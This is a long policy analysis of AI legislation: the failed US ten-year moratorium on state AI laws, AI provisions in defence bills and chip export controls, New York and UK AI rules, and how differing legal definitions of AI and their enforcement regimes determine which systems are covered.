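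The House committee on energy and commerce released its text late on a Sunday and began work on it that Tuesday, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). It approved the text the next day by 29 votes to 24, along party lines, according to National Law Review. The ban was about 450 words long, by PolitiFact's count, and covered state and local laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. Supporters said a patchwork of state laws held back innovation and hurt the United States in its competition with China.

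Before the full House voted, the drafters limited the ban to AI in interstate commerce and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

Twelve days later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she had not known about the ban when she voted for the bill. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes her as saying she thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security". If she had voted no, the bill would have failed by one vote. She blames the short time that members get to read a full text, according to Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn’t Read Trump Spending Bill*. This only partly excuses her, because Democrats on the committee had publicly attacked the ban more than a week before the vote.

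### How the Byrd rule rewrote the ban

The Senate's Byrd rule keeps non-budget matters out of reconciliation bills. Senators can object to a provision if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental", or if it changes neither spending nor revenue, nor the terms on which the government spends or collects money. If an objection succeeds, the provision comes out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it. The Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on which provisions comply. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* counts 83 objections on reconciliation bills from 1985 to 2022, of which 73 succeeded at least in part.

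The House had put the ban in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, according to the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*. Putting it there probably would not have satisfied the rule, because federal agencies would have had their systems upgraded whatever the states did about AI.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband funding. He kept its ten-year length but called it a "temporary pause". Congress had already provided $42.45 billion for a programme to extend broadband to places without it, and the budget bill would add $500 million. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive funding. Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted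 this version in June.

| | House bill | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| States affected | All | Those taking the broadband money |
| How it would work | State may not enforce its AI laws | State promises not to enforce them |
| Link to the budget | In the same section as money for federal computers | A condition on a grant |

Under the Senate version, unlike the House bill, a state with a law on hiring software could refuse the grant and continue to enforce the law. The more money a state stood to lose, the harder it would be to refuse. Split equally among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a large state could easily give up, while $42.45 billion is about $850 million each.

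Cruz said only the new $500 million was at risk. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said his wording put the whole $42 billion at risk. The programme had already committed its original funding to the states, but they still needed federal approval to spend it. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* explains that the Commerce Department could have withdrawn this older money from a state that accepted any of the new grant and then broke the condition. The parliamentarian reviewed the text again and, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), decided that it met the Byrd rule only if the condition applied to the new $500 million alone.

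*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argues that the wording on 30 June, the day before the vote, still reached all $42.45 billion of broadband funding. It also identifies a problem with enforcement. The provision was worded much like an ordinary ban, under which no state "may enforce" an AI law, so a court would probably have let an AI company use it as a defence when a state sued. But a condition in a reconciliation bill has to be a necessary term of the spending, and a company's right to defend itself in court is not a term of a broadband grant. To comply, Cruz would have had to leave enforcement to the Commerce Department, whose only remedy would be to refuse or withdraw the money.

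Using a budget bill turned a prohibition into an offer of money and shifted enforcement from the courts towards a grant-making department. It probably also made compromise harder. In an ordinary bill, members could have traded preemption for national safety or privacy rules, but in a budget bill most such rules would have had the same trouble with the Byrd rule as the original ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted that trade. She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed a federal privacy law and the Kids Online Safety Act, MeriTalk reported.

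### The 99–1 vote

By late June the ban had opponents in both parties. Inside Privacy, another Covington blog, lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Parents who had lost children to online harms also campaigned against it, according to PBS. Some Republican states had a direct interest, such as Texas, which had just passed a broad AI law that would probably have put its broadband money at risk (Texas Tribune, 2025).

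Blackburn and Cruz then agreed to cut the period to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the "vote-a-rama", the long session at the end of reconciliation when senators can propose one amendment after another. Blackburn joined Cantwell and others in proposing an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate passed it 99 to 1 on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

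The vote shows that the ban on state AI regulation had become a liability, but the 99 votes to remove it overstate how many senators objected to preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision, which he had written and defended for weeks. Once the deal had failed, other supporters had nothing to gain by voting for an unpopular measure that was sure to lose.

The ban also put the rest of the bill at risk. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, and Greene had promised to oppose it if the ban remained. The Senate passed the bill without the ban by 51 votes to 50, and the House approved that version by 218 to 214.

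### Preemption after the budget bill

Supporters of preemption next tried the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The Byrd rule does not apply to it, so it could have carried a direct ban or a full set of federal standards. But the NDAA needs votes from both parties in the Senate, and Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors strongly opposed preemption. On 2 December 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He added that Republicans were looking at other places to put it.

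President Trump then announced that he would act alone, MeriTalk reported. In an executive order on 11 December, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome state laws and withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states that had them. The Senate had voted to remove a similar condition five months earlier. The order needed no vote and took effect at once, but it cannot repeal a state law, and a later president can withdraw it.

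In April 2026 two House members, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed the American Leadership in AI Act, a bill solely about AI that combined more than 20 proposals from a bipartisan task force they had led. Settra (2026), in *The Framework Newsletter 4.28.2026*, lists its six titles, which range from technical standards and research funding to deepfakes, whistleblower protection and education. None covers preemption. Settra rightly asked whether the package would advance as a whole or whether parts of it would be added to other bills. Congress could attach many of its proposals, such as research funding, to a defence or spending bill without much opposition.

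Obernolte pursued preemption separately. In June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would displace state laws for three years instead of ten, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covered laws on the development of AI, so states would keep more power over its use. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that the draft would keep a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks in force until 2035. Congress had left a renewal of that law out of the last defence bill, so including it may have been a way to win votes for preemption. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

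None of these attempts had produced a preemption law by early December 2026, but the content of the proposals had changed greatly since the budget bill. Obernolte was no longer constrained by the Byrd rule but needed Democratic votes, so he moved to a shorter and narrower ban with some federal regulation in return.

### What passes in the defence bill

The defence bill has been much more useful for other AI provisions. Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has been in the annual defence bills. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025.

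Members of Congress had little time to study the final defence bill. The House and Senate armed services committees released the 3,086-page text late on a Sunday (McKenzie, 2025, *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*), and the Senate approved it ten days later. Committees had worked on many of the provisions for months, but an outsider would have had trouble finding out what changed in the final negotiations. For example, an earlier version defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The final act requires the Defense Department to plan for this technology but does not define it.

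Most of the AI provisions regulate the government itself. The department must write a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses, covering performance, testing, security and ethics. It must also tell Congress within 30 days if it waives its policy on autonomous weapons. The act affects private firms mainly as suppliers, through security requirements in their contracts. It bans the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from the department's systems, but anyone else in the United States can still use them.

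Basumallik and colleagues describe several weaknesses. The assessment method is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems, while developers release new frontier models many times a year. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users in a year, so the rule might miss a very powerful system that only a few officers use. A new committee on advanced AI must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but it has no staff or budget of its own. The committee was due to be set up by 1 April 2026, and three months later the department had not said publicly whether it existed.

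Congress has to pass a defence bill each year, which has the advantage of letting legislators revise its AI provisions more regularly than those in most standalone acts. The 2024 act required the department to brief Congress on changes to its autonomous weapons policy. The 2025 act added yearly reports on approved weapons, and the 2026 act added the notice of waivers. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would write much of the policy into law.

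Some riders do reach the wider economy. The 2026 act restricted American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors, and provided up to $150 million a year for two years to administer the restrictions. Another proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have restricted chip exports. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it.

### Chip controls in the 2027 bill

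Supporters tried again in 2026, and in July Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing called the planned controls a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

House and Senate leaders later agreed to include three measures, and on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee, gave the last approval they needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

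| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restricts Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chip-making machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar controls |

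Scott's role fits what Reynolds and Hanson found about spending packages, where the committee responsible for a subject still decides whether a rider goes in. His committee handles export controls, although the armed services committees handle the defence bill. Negotiators had also changed the MATCH Act's proposed ban on companies such as the Dutch firm ASML servicing restricted machines in China. The new version lets them do so with US permission.

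The timing was less reassuring, because Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened a televised hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggled chips. A hearing held after leaders have settled a text can inform the public but can do little to improve the text.

In a November column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued that Congress should leave the chip measures out because they would harm the American chip industry. As of 4 December the leaders had not released the final bill, so negotiators could still remove the measures, as they did with the GAIN AI Act. If the measures survive, they will be harder to undo than the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule was.

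### Two AI rules in New York's budget

New York's legislature passed two AI rules in its 2025 budget, as parts of a long bill on transport, economic development and the environment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in May.

The first rule covers AI companions, chatbots that simulate a continuing human relationship. Operators must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and directing the user to a crisis service. They must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Under the second rule, a business that uses a customer's personal data to set that customer's price by algorithm must display a notice in capital letters reading "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data".

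Neither rule had a final vote of its own. The budget was more than five weeks late, delayed mostly by arguments over evidence in criminal trials, involuntary psychiatric treatment and phones in schools. New York's constitution normally gives legislators three days to read a bill in its final form, but a governor can waive the wait and often does for budget bills. Hochul had announced the companion safeguards in January, though, so interested groups had months to comment on the idea.

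The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued over the pricing notice in July 2025. It argued that the state violated the First Amendment by forcing shops to speak, and that the notice made ordinary discounts sound sinister. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October. He held that the state could require the notice because it was factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to the state's interest in informing customers. The state began enforcing the rule in November, the same month the companion safeguards took effect.

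The dispute was about the content of the notice, not how legislators had passed it. A separate bill with the same wording would have met the same objection, although a hearing with retailers might have led to milder wording. The budget's main benefit was speed. New York's chatbot safeguards took effect within six months of the governor's signature, while similar duties in Canada are still in a bill. The rules are also short, and legislators can correct them in the next budget.

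### Copyright and the UK data bill

The UK government's Data (Use and Access) Bill covered subjects such as digital identity checks and customer data sharing. It did not address AI and copyright when it was introduced in the House of Lords in October 2024. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the Lords, wanted AI developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. Writers and musicians supported her because they could not enforce their rights without knowing who had copied their work.

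The government was consulting on a different plan, under which developers could train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Ministers said they wanted to address the whole subject after the consultation instead of adding one piece of it to a data bill. Kidron's side replied that developers would keep copying while the government decided.

The Lords added copyright provisions to the data bill in January 2025, and the government used its Commons majority to remove them. On 12 May the Lords voted by 272 to 125 for a new amendment on transparency. It would have cost public money, so the Commons rejected it on the ground of financial privilege. The Lords do not normally insist on such amendments. The peers therefore had to find wording that avoided a charge on public funds, whereas Cruz, in Washington, had to show that his provision was about money.

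The Lords voted for three more versions by 4 June, and the Commons rejected each of them. Peers can delay most government bills but usually give way to the elected chamber, and on 11 June they let the bill pass. The act gives ministers nine months to publish an economic assessment of the options for AI and copyright, and a report on developers' use of copyrighted works. It does not require AI developers to disclose anything.

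The same act also makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one. The Conservative peer Charlotte Owen had campaigned for this with a bill of her own, and after the Lords backed her amendment to the data bill, the government wrote a version it could accept. Both proposals began in the Lords as amendments to the same bill, but the deepfake proposal did better because ministers had already promised to act on deepfakes, while disclosure of training data conflicted with a policy they had not settled.

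### Can a rider get more scrutiny than a small bill?

The American moratorium got more scrutiny than most small bills, which usually die without a hearing. The parliamentarian reviewed its wording twice, lawyers published detailed criticism, and senators voted on it separately. Kidron's amendment also got several debates in each House, while a private bill on the same subject might have had only one.

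The moratorium drew attention mainly because it threatened laws in every state, not because it was part of a larger bill. That threat gave governors and attorneys general a strong reason to read two pages of a very long text. The moratorium was also in one of the few bills that senators can amend almost without limit before the final vote. Members usually have to accept or reject the negotiated text of a defence bill as a whole, so they can't amend its riders separately. Negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act without a separate vote, although it was at least as important to Nvidia as the moratorium was to many states.

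Even the moratorium received late and uneven scrutiny. PolitiFact notes that the outcry came after the House had voted. If the Senate had acted first, the ban might have become law before most of its opponents noticed it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* reports that Democrats on the committee asked for a markup on 11 June, but they did not get one. Much of the argument that month was about broadband grants, which entered the debate only because of the Byrd rule. That left senators less time to discuss the definition of "automated decision system", which would have determined which state laws were suspended.

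Passing a rule quickly is easier to defend when it is like New York's pricing notice, which is one sentence long and which the legislature can correct every spring. A ten-year ban on enforcing the AI laws of 50 states needed a committee markup first, because a member with two pages to read on the day of the vote could not scrutinise it as a committee would.

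## Does the vehicle decide which AI systems are covered?

Most legislators set the scope of AI rules in two steps. They define a technology, then say which uses of it bring duties. For example, Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or content. That definition covers most modern AI, but the bill's heaviest duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, which made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

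### Nine definitions

The table gives the main test in each law or bill.

| Law or bill | Vehicle | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Privacy law | Decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone |
| EU AI Act | Standalone act | AI systems that infer how to generate outputs, with most duties on a list of high-risk uses |
| AIDA, as introduced | Bundled bill | High-impact systems, which meet criteria in future regulations |
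| AIDA, with the minister's amendments | Bundled bill | Systems with an intended use in one of seven classes, and general-purpose systems |
| Bill C-36 | Privacy bill | Technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment |
| Colorado, 2024 | Consumer code | AI that is at least "a substantial factor" in a consequential decision |
| Colorado, 2026 | Consumer code | Technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision |
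| California's ADMT rules | Agency rules under a privacy act | Technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially replaces", human decision-making |
| California's SB 53 | Standalone act | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations |

Some of these tests are wider than they look. C-36 covers rules-based systems as well as machine learning (Blaney McMurtry, 2026), so a short script with fixed rules could count. Its threshold, a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, is almost the same as the GDPR's. In *CPPA problems and criticisms automated decision making*, Sookman (2022) quotes two examples from the GDPR's preamble: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

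AIDA originally defined a high-impact system as one that met the criteria for a high-impact system, which an MP called a tautology in a speech published on openparliament.ca. The minister's amendments listed seven classes of use and also changed what counted as AI. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows both versions. The original covered only systems that processed "data related to human activities", but the amended version covered any system that used a model to make inferences. For example, the original text would probably have left out an AI system that an emergency service used to predict floods from river levels. The amended text could have made it high-impact, because emergency services were in one of the seven classes.

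SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for the computing operations used to develop a model. The total includes later fine-tuning and other major changes as well as the original training run. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it would reach 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

### Three systems

To compare the definitions, take three systems:

- a hiring tool that scores 500 résumés and proposes a shortlist of 20, which a recruiter approves
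- a companion chatbot that acts as a friend to its users but makes no decisions about them
- a frontier model that a large company has trained with more than 10^26 operations and is still testing privately.

The next table shows whether each system would come under the rules that go with each definition, assuming that all nine were in force.

| | Hiring tool | Companion chatbot | Unreleased frontier model |
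|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Depends on the recruiter | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Mainly notice to users | A few duties |
| AIDA, as introduced | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AIDA, as amended | Yes | At least notice to users | Checks before release |
| Bill C-36 | Yes, for some employers | Probably not | No |
| Colorado, 2024 | Yes | Notice to users | No |
| Colorado, 2026 | Almost certainly | No | No |
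| California's ADMT rules | Depends on the recruiter | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | Only the underlying model | Yes |

#### The hiring tool

Article 22 of the GDPR applies if the recruiter's approval is a formality, because the software then makes the decision. The EU AI Act covers the tool whatever the recruiter does, because it lists recruitment software as high-risk and doesn't allow tools that score individuals to use the exemption for minor tasks. Nobody can say whether AIDA as introduced would have covered the tool, because the government never wrote the criteria. The amended version put hiring in the first of its seven classes.

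C-36 covers even software that only assists a recruiter. But Canada's current federal privacy law protects job applicants only at federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines. If C-36 keeps that limit, it will not cover a clothing shop that uses the same tool.

Colorado's 2024 act covered the tool because its score could change who got an interview. The 2026 act covers the tool only if the score affected the outcome, and a ranking that eliminated 480 people almost certainly did.

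Hiring is one of seven kinds of employment decision in California's rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), according to Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*. An employer can avoid the rules through human involvement, but only if the reviewer analyses the output, under the test quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*. If software shortlists 20 of 500 résumés and a recruiter reads only those 20, the recruiter has arguably not reviewed the 480 rejections. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) refused to exempt software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants by search term, saying the rules would apply if the software made a significant decision without human involvement.

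SB 53 does not cover the tool, which needs far less computing than a frontier model.

#### The companion chatbot

Article 22 does not apply to the chatbot because it makes no significant decision about its users, although the rest of the GDPR protects what they tell it. The EU AI Act requires the provider to ensure users know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, and bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It is again unclear whether AIDA as introduced would have covered the chatbot. The amended version would have required a notice wherever someone could mistake an AI system for a person, even if the system was not high-impact. It might have imposed more requirements on a chatbot that acted as a therapist, because Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expected the health-care class to include systems that give health advice directly to Canadians online.

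C-36's rules on automated decisions probably do not apply to ordinary conversation, which is why Canada's government wrote separate chatbot duties in C-34. Colorado's 2024 act required only a notice that the user was talking to AI, unless this was obvious. The 2026 act removed that duty, but legislators passed a separate chatbot act in the same session. California's ADMT rules apply only to significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. SB 53 would impose duties only on the developer of the model behind a chatbot, and only if that model was large enough.

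#### The unreleased frontier model

Article 22, C-36's rules on automated decisions and California's ADMT rules apply only when a system is used to make a decision about a person, so they do not cover a model still in testing. The privacy laws behind those rules may still restrict the use of personal data in training. Colorado's 2024 act exempted research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. The state's 2026 act does not cover a model until someone uses or sells it for decisions about individuals.

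AIDA as introduced could have applied to the model, because it covered the design and development of AI systems. The developer would have had to assess whether the model was high-impact, but there were no criteria for this. The amended version would have applied only once a system was on the market or in use, but the developer of a general-purpose system would still have had to finish several tasks before its first release, including testing its safeguards and having a qualified outsider assess its compliance.

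The EU AI Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. But it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach that level. SB 53 reaches furthest into development, because it applies once a developer starts training a frontier model. It also requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

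These results suggest that only laws with provisions written for powerful models clearly reach a model that has no users yet. Privacy rules apply only when personal data is involved, and many also require a decision about someone, while consumer rules require a consumer. This pattern does not prove that the vehicle determines coverage, because legislators who are worried about frontier models are also more likely to write a separate law. Comparing laws that used the same vehicle would be a better test.

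### Two definitions in one consumer code

Colorado's two AI acts suggest that the legislative vehicle does not settle which systems are covered. Legislators put both acts in Part 17 of the consumer code, but lawyers see differences in coverage and disagree about which act is wider. Holland & Knight (2026) argued that the new definition covers more technologies, while Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) called the revised law narrower.

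The 2024 and 2026 acts could each apply to some systems that the other probably would not. Suppose a landlord's program gives applicants two points for each year in a steady job and subtracts five for an eviction. The 2024 act probably did not cover this program, because it follows a fixed formula and infers nothing. The 2026 act can cover it, because the technology only has to process personal data and use computation. Suppose instead that a lender uses AI to predict flood damage to an apartment block from satellite images, then refuses all mortgages there. The 2024 act could have covered that system, but the 2026 act probably does not, unless the system also processes personal data.

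The Colorado General Assembly also changed the exemptions in its 2026 act. The 2024 act listed technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets and some anti-fraud software, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. But a system that was not a substantial factor was not high-risk anyway, so the list exempted nothing. The 2026 act drops this condition from most of its exemptions. If a bank's identity check mistakes an honest customer for a fraudster and stops her opening an account, the 2024 act could have entitled her to an explanation. The new act probably does not, because it excludes fraud prevention from its definition of a consequential decision. That definition also leaves out legal services, which the 2024 definition included.

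Other drafts would have covered different systems. BSA (2024), a software trade group, proposed defining "high-risk" by a system's intended purpose. That definition could have excluded a general-purpose model that an employer adapted for hiring without the developer's knowledge.

The Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026), the governor's task force, wrote a chatbot exemption much like the one in the 2026 act. Its framework exempted technology that was not "intended to be used in a consequential decision" and whose terms of use prohibited such use. The act says "intended by a person", which may help cover an employer that pastes résumés into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. The employer is a person who intended that use, so the exemption should not protect it, even if the chatbot's terms forbid the practice. But the developer would have no duty to give the employer documentation, because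 it did not sell the chatbot for hiring.

None of these changes required moving the law out of the consumer code. The task force and the lobbyists were arguing about the wording of Part 17, and that wording determined who had to comply.

### "Replace", "facilitate" and "assist"

The California Privacy Protection Agency also greatly changed which systems its rules covered without changing the vehicle. An early draft covered technology that could "facilitate human decisionmaking". In the November 2024 draft, as quoted by Workplace Privacy Report, this became "substantially facilitate", which meant using the technology's output as a key factor. The final rules use "replace" or "substantially replace" instead.

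The effect depends on how the recruiter uses the tool. Suppose one recruiter approves its shortlist without reading any résumés. Another reads all of them and considers other evidence, but gives most weight to the score. A third makes her own ranking and uses the score only to break ties.

| Wording | Approves without reading | Gives most weight to the score | Uses the score to break ties |
|---|---|---|---|
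| GDPR: "solely" | Covered | Possibly covered | Not covered |
| California, final: "substantially replace" | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| California, November 2024: "substantially facilitate" | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| California, early draft: "facilitate" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Bill C-36: "assists" | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The GDPR entry for the second recruiter is uncertain because of the *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores.

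Some commenters told the CPPA that "substantially replace" made the rules much weaker, because people tend to rely too heavily on automated systems even when they are supposed to check the output. They wanted the reviewer to have enough time and resources, as well as authority. The CPPA replied that a reviewer must already analyse the output, and so must take the time needed to do it. That reading is sensible, but an employer might not find it in the text. The rules set no minimum time, and a recruiter who approves 200 results in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each.

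Other commenters thought the definition was still too broad. One argued that the rules should not apply to a company that makes a decision using only a calculator. The CPPA disagreed because a business could otherwise avoid the rules by using an exempt tool to replace human judgment. California's rules can therefore cover a calculator but not an advanced language model whose output a person properly reviews. This scope makes more sense in a privacy rule about decisions that nobody checks than it would in an AI rule.

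### How definitions move between vehicles

The same wording can appear in very different laws. In *Using privacy laws to regulate automated decision making*, Sookman (2021) traced the definition in Canada's first privacy bill to a directive on the federal government's own use of automated systems. The definition's phrase about assisting or replacing human judgment is now in C-36, the third privacy bill.

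The test of whether a system "infers" has spread even further. It comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Versions of it appear in the EU's standalone act, Colorado's 2024 addition to its consumer code, and the amendments to AIDA, which was part of a bundled bill.

Even two laws in one bill can use different definitions. C-27's privacy part regulated "automated decision systems", while AIDA regulated "artificial intelligence systems". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* recommended a single definition for both acts, based on how people use a system rather than the technique behind it.

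The vehicle limits an agency more than it limits a legislature. California's privacy agency first defined the covered technology as tools that "facilitate" human decision-making, and later as tools that "substantially replace" it. Every version covered only technology that processes personal information, because the agency was writing rules under a privacy act. California's legislators had no such restriction when they wrote SB 53. They put it in the Business and Professions Code, which also contains many consumer rules, but their definition mentions neither consumers nor personal data.

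Some limits on coverage have nothing to do with the vehicle. AIDA applied only to AI in international and interprovincial trade, mainly because the Canadian parliament has limited constitutional powers. A separate AI bill would have faced the same limit. That bill could have covered government departments, which AIDA excluded, but ministers preferred to regulate those through the internal directive.

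Legislators can write almost any definition into almost any vehicle, though amendment rules make this harder in some than in others. Drafters of a separate bill have to decide what to cover, since they have no existing definition of "personal data" or "consumer" to rely on.

### One company, several definitions

A bank that used the same hiring tool in Dublin, Denver, San Francisco and Toronto would face different rules in each city. In Dublin, the tool is high-risk under the EU AI Act, although most of the duties start only in December 2027. In Denver, from January 2027, the bank will have to tell applicants that it uses the tool and explain the tool's role to those who are rejected. In Toronto, if C-36 passes, the bank will have to publish a general account of its automated systems and explain results on request. In San Francisco, the bank may have no duties under the ADMT rules if its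 recruiters review the results properly.

Human review has different legal effects in California and Colorado. California uses its standard for human review to determine whether the ADMT duties apply at all. Colorado sets a similar standard for reviewers, but rejected applicants can request the review only after the decision. If the bank has people carefully review every application, it may avoid California's duties but must still comply with Colorado's. Colorado's attorney general could then decide that the score did not materially influence a particular decision, but the bank would have to examine each case to rely on that argument.

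Definitions can also conflict within a single state. California's civil rights regulations on hiring software, in force since October 2025, cover systems that "facilitate" human decisions, a word the privacy agency dropped. The bank's San Francisco office might therefore owe applicants no ADMT notice but still have to keep the tool's records for a discrimination case. *Government Code section 11546.45.5* uses another definition for state government, covering software that can "assist or replace" an official's discretion and that materially affects people.

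A single company can also meet several definitions in one law. Under the amended AIDA, a system could be both general-purpose and high-impact. A developer that sold a general-purpose model for hiring would have had to meet both sets of duties.

Legislators can reduce the duplication without changing the definitions. Colorado's 2026 act lets a lender send one notice to satisfy both federal credit law and the state act, if it contains everything the state requires. The 2024 act would have let a company reuse an impact assessment made for another law if it was reasonably similar to the one the act required. Measures like these cut paperwork, but companies still have to work out which laws apply.

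### Would a common definition help?

Businesses make the strongest case for common definitions, because they pay lawyers to compare the existing ones. Canada's innovation ministry reported that companies had stressed the cost of dealing with different definitions in different countries, and it cited this as a reason for adopting the OECD's approach. Commenters in California likewise asked the privacy agency to coordinate with legislators so that "consequential" and "significant" decisions would not mean different things. Common definitions could also help members of the public, such as a job applicant rejected by software, who should not have to learn four definitions to find out whether she can ask why.

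The main argument against a single definition is that the laws have different purposes. A right to an explanation should probably cover simple scripts, since a crude formula can produce as unfair a rejection as an advanced model. The same definition in a law on catastrophic risk would require landlords who score applicants with a points system to write safety frameworks. SB 53's threshold, if legislators used it everywhere, would cover hardly any hiring software. A mistake in a shared definition would also affect every law that used it, although legislators could correct it in one place.

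A shared definition of AI would achieve less on its own than it seems. Colorado's 2024 act and the EU AI Act define an AI system in nearly the same words but list different uses. The EU's list includes policing and border control, while Colorado's included legal services and housing. The bank would probably benefit more from a common meaning of "significant decision" and "human involvement".

Laws on frontier models could share a threshold. Currently, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's. These thresholds are easy to check and apply before release, but they measure the computing used to train a model rather than its capabilities. California's SB 53 therefore requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year.

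States may find it harder to keep a common definition than to write one. Colorado and Connecticut began 2024 with identical AI bills, but Colorado replaced the main definition within two years of passing its version.

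## Who enforces the rules, and what have they done so far?

A company that meets several legal definitions of AI usually answers to several regulators. A bank in Dublin, for example, answers to Ireland's data protection authority under the GDPR. When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, a financial supervisor will normally check the bank's credit-scoring software, and a different authority may check its hiring software. In Colorado, by contrast, the attorney general enforces both the state's AI act and its privacy act.

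### Powers, penalties and private lawsuits

The table compares the main enforcers. For the EU laws, it gives the highest tier of fines, which is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Can individuals sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% | Yes |
| California's privacy act | Privacy agency and attorney general | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional | Only over some data breaches |
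| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission | Usually none for a first violation, then over $50,000 for each breach of an order | No |
| Texas consumer law | Attorney general | $10,000 per violation | Yes, if they are consumers |
| Colorado's 2026 AI act | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | No |
| EU AI Act | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | €35 million or 7% | No, but they can complain |
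| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Only employees punished for raising concerns |

European data protection authorities can order a firm to stop using certain data, and in most countries they can fine it themselves. A US attorney general normally has to sue and convince a judge, or negotiate a settlement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, can issue orders that usually last 20 years.

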